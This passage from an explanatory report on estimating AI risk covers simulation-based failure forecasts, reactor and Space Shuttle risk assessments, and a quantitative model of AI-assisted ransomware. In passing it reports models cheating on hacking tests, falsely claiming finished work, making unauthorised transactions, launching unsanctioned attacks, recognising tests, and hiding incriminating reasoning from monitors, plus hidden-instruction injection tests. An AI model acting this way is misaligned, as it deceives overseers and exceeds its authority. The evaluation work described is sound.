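The researchers traced most of the largest errors to the simulation, such as differences between how they ran the model and how it ran for the public. If the simulation had reproduced the public conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5, so better engineering may remove much of the problem. But real rates also change from week to week. For a single model, this variation was typically larger than the change from one model to the next, so a forecast can be right for one week and wrong for another.

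OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion. Williams and colleagues suggest that future work oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling. So far, researchers have checked forecasts against real use only for fairly common failures, and the method for very rare ones has passed only laboratory checks.

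### When the test differs from use

A small change in wording can make an estimate badly wrong. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. One request had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4 in its original wording, and a 19% chance in its most effective rewording. They used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But if they split the rewordings at random, nearly every request had versions in both groups, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work on new requests.

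Old conversations are a better guide than this might suggest. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the simulation on 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. For recent OpenAI models, 95% of the forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours linked to tool use and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done. People rarely gave chatbots such tasks in 2023 and 2024.

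OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model it released in September, warns that failure rates on deliberately hard tests don't represent ordinary use. One test gave models a chance to cheat on extremely difficult hacking tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to cheat in 55% of cases and Astra in none, but OpenAI says Astra's result is limited evidence about other tasks.

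**Users who search for failures.** Jones and colleagues assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. But someone who wants a harmful answer can revise their prompt after each refusal, which makes their prompts much more likely to get one. Repeated attempts also raise their chance of succeeding at least once. The security company Gray Swan tested models by hiding malicious instructions in material they had to read. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To turn such figures into a rate of successful attacks, a developer would need to know how many attackers there will be and how hard they will try.

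**Models that recognise a test.** If a model behaves better when it detects a test, adding test prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of conversations from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This is a strong argument for building tests from real conversations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra before its release and often found signs that it recognised the tests. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about the model either way.

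Some of these difficulties remain in simulations. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and found about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags came from checking the reasoning that the model writes before acting. But OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so part of the fall could reflect poorer detection.

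**Clustered failures.** A test that finds no failures is also weaker evidence when failures cluster, as when a trick for misusing a chatbot spreads among its users. If 100,000 independent conversations produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.003% with 95% confidence. If the conversations instead fell into 1,000 groups of 100, and each group always passed or failed as a whole, they would count as only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound would be 0.3%.

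### From bad answers to harm

All these rates measure how often a model produces certain outputs, whereas a risk estimate requires the likelihood of harm. An answer that contains one of Jones and colleagues' keywords may be useless to the person who receives it, or may repeat information found in a textbook. How often a failure occurs also doesn't show how severe it is. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it supported extremism, but fabricated facts aren't necessarily the greater danger.

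The rate of harm is the rate of bad answers multiplied by the chance that a bad answer leads to harm. Suppose a model gives a billion answers and 5 in every 100,000 are bad, which makes 50,000 bad answers. If 1 in 1,000 of these leads to harm, there will be about 50 harmful events. If 1 in a million does, there will probably be none. Developers can read the answers but seldom learn what people did with them, so the chance of harm is often a guess. When that guess could be off by a factor of 1,000, an error of a factor of 1.5 in the rate of bad answers hardly matters.

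The gap is smaller for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks themselves), because an agent that deletes the wrong files has already done the damage. But the failure rate still depends on the product around the model. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38% of cases. When its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the figure fell to 7.4%.

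An output rate is most useful for comparing two models that will serve the same users with the same safeguards. If a bad answer from either model is equally likely to lead to harm, the model that gives half as many bad answers should cause about half as much harm, even if that likelihood is unknown. The assumption is doubtful when the newer model is more capable, because its bad answers may be fewer but more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

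## Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle: calculated likelihoods compared with what happened

Developers can run a language model thousands of times before releasing it, but nobody could test a nuclear reactor that way. By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year) without a core melting. By the rule of three, this record showed only that the yearly chance of a melt was below about 1.5% per reactor. To get a more useful figure, engineers had to calculate it from how often pumps and valves failed and people made mistakes, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. NASA later did the same for the Space Shuttle. Both sets of estimates can now be compared with decades of experience, and people who assess AI risks have borrowed the method.

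### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safeguard and traces it back to the smaller failures that could cause it, which gives the probability for one branch of the event tree.

In a hypothetical reactor, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then has to start. It needs only one of its two pumps, each of which fails on 1 start in 100. Both pumps run on the same power supply, which fails 1 time in 1,000. In the fault tree, emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail independently (1 time in 10,000) or if the power supply fails (1 time in 1,000), for a total probability of about 0.0011. If the core melts, the building around the reactor fails to contain the radioactive material 1 time in 10.

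| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | 0.001 × 0.9989 | About 1 in 1,000 years |
| Core melts, building holds | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.9 | About 1 in 1 million years |
| Core melts, building fails | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1 | About 1 in 9 million years |

The trees also show where to spend money. The power supply causes about 91% of the cooling failures, so a third pump would reduce them by only 9%. A backup power supply would reduce them by 82%, even if it failed 1 time in 10.

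Suppose pipes break ten times as often as the engineers think. Every melt frequency in the table is then ten times too low, but the backup supply is still a better purchase than the third pump. If the power supply actually fails only 1 time in 100,000, however, the pumps are the weak point and the ranking is wrong too. An error that affects all the options equally doesn't change their ranking, but an error in one of them may.

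### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full assessment of this kind for reactors. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took about 60 people three years and cost $4 million. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, and one official wondered whether they dared to start "till we really know how".

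Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year across the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980. The team said its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction, which for core melts gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year.

Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers. It put the chance that any of 100 reactors would have an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

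After a congressman complained about the study, particularly its summary, the commission appointed seven outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the error margins were "greatly understated", but couldn't say by how much.

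They found errors in both directions. Data on many parts were scarce, some of the statistics were wrong, and the team had no good way to quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once, as the loss of the power supply does in the example. The reviewers also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by staff added as little to the risk as the team had concluded. But regulators' habit of making cautious assumptions had pushed some figures up, and so had the team's inability to account for operators who improvise during an accident, as they did at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

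In January 1979 the commission accepted the criticism. In a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said they no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident in the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that they probably overstated the risk and that, if they understated it, they did so by a factor of less than four.

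### Why regulators kept the method

The commissioners rejected the overall number but supported wider use of the method. They told their staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. The staff could still use the probabilities to compare designs, and could use the method to rank possible accidents by importance if the accidents were similar enough that gaps in the data would not spoil the comparison.

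Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that require the reactor to shut down) were important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had already found that this ranking deserved more attention, and complained that the commission's research and rules still didn't reflect it.

About ten weeks after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident involved all three of the neglected contributors: a transient shut the reactor down, a valve stuck open and leaked coolant, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

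The study hadn't predicted this accident in detail. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett note in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the core melted mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment. Rasmussen's team had omitted this factor from its calculation of the chance that emergency cooling water would fail to reach the core. The ranking was still useful, because a regulator who had acted on it would have worked on small leaks and operator errors before 1979.

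### How accurate was 1 in 20,000?

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues calculate a rate of about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the 1975 estimate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, or one per 2,000. Benjamin and colleagues therefore conclude that the risk in 1975 was four to ten times what the 1975 study had predicted.

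This comparison is uncertain. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 throughout, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. The observed rate also depends on how people count accidents. Fukushima counts once here because one earthquake and tsunami caused it, but counting its three meltdowns separately raises the rate to about 1 in 3,000. Leaving out Chernobyl, a Soviet design that the American study didn't cover, lowers it. Nearly four decades of operation therefore suggest that the estimate was too low, but not precisely by how much. The study's stated margin covers the factor of four but not the factor of ten.

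Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a risk that analysts already understood. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the calculated rate of 1 in 20,000. They take this as a sign that the calculation was roughly right for the kinds of accident it included, but too low overall because it left others out. A single accident is weak evidence that the calculation was right about the risks it included. There is better evidence that omissions made it too low, since operators at Chernobyl caused the disaster through mistakes of a kind that analysts had not modelled.

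### The Space Shuttle

NASA's estimates for the Shuttle differed far more. *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Over 100 flights, the engineers' figure implies a 63% chance of at least one loss, and the managers' figure implies 0.1%.

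Evidence available at the time counted against the managers' figure. Solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's boosters, had failed on about 1 in 25 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights. Even if mature rockets failed only half as often, the managers were assuming a further 2,000-fold improvement.

Benjamin and colleagues collected the formal estimates, which can be compared with the final record.

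| Period | Basis | Chance of losing shuttle and crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Consultants' engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Consultants' analysis with more failure data | 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first, partial risk assessment | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished follow-up | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full risk assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| 1981 to 2011 | Actual record: 2 losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

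The two losses were *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million, so the record is enough to reject it. The record isn't enough to choose between 1 in 35 and 1 in 234, because the 95% interval for two losses in 135 flights runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. NASA also kept changing the Shuttle, so the record gives an average across different versions of it.

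*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest model and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. According to a newspaper summary relayed in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), the risk was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the very first flight. Even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was therefore about ten times too low for the early flights.

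These figures also come from a model. If they are right, there was only about a 7% chance that none of the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last one would end in a loss. NASA may have been that lucky, or the recalculated risks may be somewhat too high.

The Shuttle flew safely two dozen times before the *Challenger* accident, but Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40%. In 1998 a new way of applying insulating foam to the fuel tank raised it by about 80%, because more foam broke off and hit the shuttle. A piece of foam later made the hole in *Columbia*'s wing that destroyed the shuttle. NASA's 1 in 234 estimate, its lowest after *Challenger*, also dates from 1998.

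Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed assessment before *Challenger* would have put the shuttle's risk at about a fifth of its true level. Engineers knew that cold could stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working and that foam could damage the shuttle, but they underestimated both dangers. Those two dangers account for most of the risk that the assessment would have missed, so it would probably have ranked them too low as well as underestimating the total.

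New rockets in general fail more often than their builders calculate. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that the models used for these calculations usually describe a mature vehicle, after flights have exposed the early faults and engineers have fixed them. In data that Benjamin and colleagues compiled, 28% of the first five launches of new rockets failed, compared with 7% of all launches.

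Benjamin and colleagues therefore recommend a safety margin. If the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 100 and similar systems have turned out five times as risky as calculated, the calculated risk should be no higher than 1 in 500. The margin's reliability depends on the comparison with similar systems, and a new technology may have no similar systems to compare it with.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

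Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general argument about very small calculated probabilities. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound, so that ¬A means it is flawed. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A).

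Say a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. The reader also thinks that a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and gives it another one in a thousand. The overall probability is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had said one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

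The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues use the same figure in their own example and call it rather optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in the calculations, and P(A) is the chance that all three are adequate. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

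The weak point of the formula is P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues accept that this is generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the overall estimate of the risk depends heavily on P(X|¬A).

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
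| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

The formula is therefore more useful for showing why to distrust a tiny estimate than for producing a better one. It matters most when someone uses such an estimate to dismiss a danger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance that a particle collider would create a dangerous black hole at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the physics must be vastly greater.

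Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw in a calculation can mean the true risk is lower when the estimate is larger, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too low by far more than it can be too high. Small doubts also affect larger estimates much less. If a calculation gives 10% and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the overall probability must lie between 9.99% and 10.09%.

Another objection is that no reassurance could ever be enough, because every argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall probability in the example falls to about two in a billion. But arguments that rely on the same theory or data can fail together, just as pumps that share a power supply can.

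### Applying the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a procedure, with a spreadsheet to guide assessors. They work through a list of an AI system's features: what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they ask what harm would become possible if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same.

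Assessors then write scenarios that trace the steps from the feature to the harm. They can reason forwards with event trees or backwards from the harm with fault trees. Each scenario gets one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels for a stated period. To find the likelihood, they estimate each step and combine the results, for example by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks use the same kind of chain.

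Wisakanto and colleagues made the likelihood levels broad to avoid false precision, which makes sense when data are scarce. The highest level covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. The seven levels between them span 11 factors of ten, so some must be wider than one factor of ten. Knowing the band doesn't settle a decision if the break-even likelihood falls inside it. The lowest bands also have the problem that Ord and colleagues describe, because an assessor who picks "rarer than 1 in a trillion" is implicitly ruling out a mistake in their own reasoning.

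The assessors record their evidence and assumptions for each scenario. If team members disagree, they compare their reasons, then use the highest remaining estimate. The spreadsheet converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9 and reports the highest risk level for each group of features.

Choosing the highest figure helps to keep averaging from hiding a serious danger. But it also raises the results, while any scenario that nobody thought of makes them too low. Lewis and colleagues found biases in both directions in the reactor study, so they couldn't say whether the total was too high or too low.

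AI lacks several features that made the method work for reactors. An engineer can divide a reactor into pumps and valves and look up how often each one fails. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that a modern AI system doesn't divide into parts in this way. Its behaviour can also change when developers retrain it, and it may fail in ways that nobody put in the tree. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The harm is also harder to trace because it may spread through markets, institutions and other AI systems, whereas the reactor team could model a radioactive cloud with weather records and census data.

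*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the difference from older technologies is only one of degree, since the Shuttle engineers' odds weren't based on large trials either. It adds that experts often have to give rough probabilities for decisions that can't wait. This is a fair reason to make an estimate but a weaker one for trusting it, given that the Shuttle engineers had thousands of earlier rocket flights to learn from and were apparently still wrong by a factor of about ten.

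Wisakanto and colleagues say their procedure produces "quantified absolute risk estimates". In 1979 the American nuclear regulator told its staff not to calculate absolute failure probabilities without adequate data, and there is far less data on most severe AI harms than there was on reactor parts. On their website, PRA for AI, the framework's developers list subjective probabilities and unforeseen risks among its weaknesses.

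The regulator's other rule, that rankings are acceptable when the items are similar, is easier to follow. Assessors could reasonably use the procedure to compare two safeguards against the same kind of misuse, because an error in the estimated number of attackers would affect both equally. Ranking an AI-assisted epidemic against a financial crash is much harder to defend. The two estimates are based on different evidence and guesses, so there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel out.

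## AI-assisted cyberattacks: likelihoods calculated from a chain of uncertain steps

Like a reactor accident, a cyberattack requires several steps in sequence, so analysts can estimate its likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Cyberattacks are also far more common than core melts, which should make those probabilities easier to estimate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, who works at the research organisation SaferAI, tried this with Quarks and other colleagues for attackers who use AI. They express the result as an expected loss in dollars per year.

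Their method has six steps. They choose scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the losses without AI, pick tests that indicate what an AI system can do, estimate how such a system would change each part of the model, and combine the parts in a simulation.

### Nine kinds of attack

The team sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, which gave far more combinations than they could model. They kept those that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI, and dropped near-duplicates. With advice from four security specialists, they arrived at nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to spies working for a leading state.

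Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

Counting attackers and attempts separately lets the team distinguish between AI that draws in new criminals and AI that leads existing ones to attempt more attacks. The team took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so it multiplied the steps' chances of success to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

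The team decided against building a tree of every route through a particular company's network, although this would be closer to the fault trees that engineers draw for reactors. They did so because data on particular networks are sparse and specialists might have had to answer an impossible number of questions.

### The losses without AI

The worked example that the team published is for ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. The criminals steal a company's files, lock its copies and demand payment. The baseline, which assumes that AI gives them no real help, is

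10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The 6.4% is the product of nine probabilities, one for each step, ranging from 50% to 90%. The team also gave a range for each step. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives 0.1%, and multiplying the high ends gives 43%.

The figure of 10 groups, with a range of 1 to 40, comes from another chain of estimates. The team assumed that about 700 criminals or groups carry out ransomware attacks, extrapolating from the roughly 190 that worked with one large gang. They assumed that 200 of these are groups of about ten people. They then multiplied by the shares they estimated would attack companies of this size (40%), both steal and lock files (40%), and break in by the route in the scenario (29%). Published figures relevant to the share that both steal and lock files ranged from 30% to 96%, depending on what each source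 counted.

Criminals don't publish their failures, so the number of attempts is also a guess. The team estimated 150 a year from the time an attack takes, 400 from how often a group would need a payment to stay motivated, and 350 from past successes, dividing about 35 successes per group by an assumed success rate of 10%. They settled on 200. But 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate give only about 13 successes, not 35. Starting from the number of successes would avoid part of this problem, because if the success rate is lower than assumed, the number of attempts must be higher, and the two errors cancel out.

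### From test scores to attackers' results

To estimate the effect of AI, the team needed to measure what AI systems can do. After examining more than 20 sets of security tests, they chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. For each factor, they asked what its value would be if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Some factors are only weakly linked to the tests. For example, the team tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench, but noted that payment size probably has little to do with either test.

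The answers came from a Delphi procedure, in which specialists give estimates separately, discuss one another's reasons, and then estimate again. Answering alone first makes it harder for one confident speaker to sway everyone's estimates. The team approached 43 security specialists, and nine took part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, led the discussion.

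The ransomware model alone required 50 such estimates from each person, so the specialists made estimates only for that model. For the other eight models, the team instructed Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst. One human specialist then looked for implausible values.

Both Claude and nine specialists gave estimates for the ransomware model. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average, but its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The specialists' estimates of the increase in total losses were much larger than Claude's, in some cases more than ten times as large. Claude's five sets of answers varied less than the specialists' answers, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five came from the same language model and probably shared its mistakes.

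In two of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected losses. Claude's explanation was that unreliable tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But part of the reduction came from the width of its ranges. For quantities, the team calculates the mean as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the most likely number of attackers is 10 and the range is 1 to 40, which gives a mean of 13.5. If an estimator narrows the range to 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10 and expected losses drop by 26%, even though the most likely number of attackers is still 10.

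### Combining the estimates

The team arranged each model as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain quantity to the quantities that depend on it. Here the arrows run from the test scores to the factors, and from each step of the attack to the next. If B is the test score and s₁, s₂ and so on are successes in each step, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × P(s₃ | s₂, B) × …

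Raising the score changes every factor that depends on it. Analysts can also use a fuller network to reason backwards, for example from a successful attack to its likely cause, but SaferAI's networks are too simple for that.

A Monte Carlo simulation then calculates how the uncertainty in each factor affects the total. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its estimated range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The spread of the results is the error margin. Each run uses a single estimator's answers, so if someone is pessimistic about every factor, all the values in their runs reflect that.

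The team published these yearly losses for the ransomware scenario, using Claude's estimates.

| AI available to attackers | 5% of runs below | Most likely | 5% of runs above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest test tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The baseline of $102 million comes from a single multiplication rather than a simulation, so its closeness to $103 million doesn't mean that AI had no effect.

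A defence that halved these losses for $1 million a year would be worth buying anywhere in the first range. At $50 million a year, the same defence would pay for itself only if the losses exceeded $100 million. That figure is near the middle of the range, so the estimate doesn't settle whether to buy the defence at that price. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

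### How errors grow along the chain

Suppose analysts multiply five quantities, each known to within a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, some estimates will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out. The standard rule for combining independent errors, applied to logarithms because the quantities are multiplied, gives a combined error of a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. If all the errors go the same way, the combined error is a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

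Most real cases lie in between. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the exponent is √(5 + 20ρ).

| Correlation between errors | Combined error factor | Range around an estimate of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | $9 million to $1.2 billion |
| 0.2 | 27 | $4 million to $2.7 billion |
| 0.5 | 70 | $1.4 million to $7 billion |
| 1 | 243 | $0.4 million to $24 billion |

Even a weak correlation therefore more than doubles the error factor. In the ransomware model, the same arithmetic applies to the costs of recovering from attacks, which make up most of the losses.

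| Factor, with late-2025 AI | 5% of runs below | 5% of runs above | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.44% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $1.84 million | 7 |

If these four errors were independent, the top of the total's range would be about 200 times the bottom. In the simulation it is about 220 times, from $6.2 million to $1.38 billion. The simulation therefore treats the errors as nearly independent, even though it keeps each estimator's answers together. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the range would run from $0.3 million to $9.5 billion, a ratio of about 29,000.

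The errors are probably correlated. If high test scores are poor predictors of success in real attacks, the estimated effect of AI will be too large in every factor. The same is true if AI companies' safeguards keep criminals from using the systems, since the risk models assume unrestricted access.

SaferAI's team called independence "a limiting assumption" in the discussion below *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary of the work on the forum LessWrong. They could use copulas, functions that link the distributions of several quantities, to specify how the factors move together. But specialists would then also have to estimate the strength of each link, and the team weren't sure that poor estimates would be better than none.

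### Asking for the total directly

A critic in the same discussion argued that specialists would give better estimates if SaferAI described the AI system to them and asked how much damage it would cause. The specialists could then account for reactions that the models leave out. For example, if attacks became very profitable, more criminals would attempt them, and if losses rose sharply, companies would spend more on defence or governments would step in.

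SaferAI's team replied that specialists find narrow questions easier to answer, and cited older research in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. People answering a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. The critic thought this made agreement on narrow questions less reassuring. If specialists agree on every step but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a model that the organisers chose hides that disagreement.

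The critic has the stronger case on total losses, because the omitted reactions could change the total greatly and nobody has shown that the chain gives a better figure. But a company couldn't tell from a single estimate of the total which step to defend. SaferAI's team said they would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to correct the chain, but hadn't had the time or money.

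### Attacks missing from the list

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, takes the direct approach to an attack that isn't among the nine. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. GovAI asked specialists what would happen if AI that could help make worms became widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled, and their median for expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI warns that the sample was small and the uncertainty high. Still, this one missing scenario could cost several times as much as the top of SaferAI's range for ransomware.

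All nine scenarios also begin with a human attacker. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Because the scenarios' risk models start with the number of criminals, they leave out attacks that an AI carries out without a criminal's instruction.

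Even known types of attack can be hard to add to a risk model. If amateurs have never attacked a certain kind of industrial plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that the wider problem of missing scenarios arises because general-purpose AI has open-ended uses.

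Carpenter and colleagues designed their method, which pairs scenario writers with insurance underwriters, to address gaps like these. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each round of writing and pricing should move some disasters from the third group to the second. An estimate based only on past events puts the cost of both groups at zero.

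Suppose familiar attacks cost $1 billion a year. The writers add two possible disasters, one that would cost $50 billion and another that would cost $500 billion. The underwriters give the first a 1% chance each year and the second a 0.1% chance. Each adds $0.5 billion to the expected yearly loss, which doubles to $2 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently. This makes sense because people who have spent weeks on a story may start to find it likely, and added details can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to limit excessive pessimism, since underwriters can give an implausible story a low probability.

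However, the underwriters would have no past claims to guide them. If they put the chance of the $500 billion disaster at 1% instead of 0.1%, the total in the example would rise from $2 billion to $6.5 billion. The proposal is therefore more useful for finding missing scenarios than for calculating a total.

### How long the inputs last

SaferAI ran its simulations with the best AI systems of October 2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer systems then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold if it doubled every eight months and 5.9-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

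AISI also tests whether AI systems can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete all 32 steps of one such test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best system completed 16 steps on average. A later version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

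AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so these success rates may be too high for well-defended companies. Scores on other tests have also risen quickly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 59% on tests of a whole attack, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category of a separate set that used real software and hardware.

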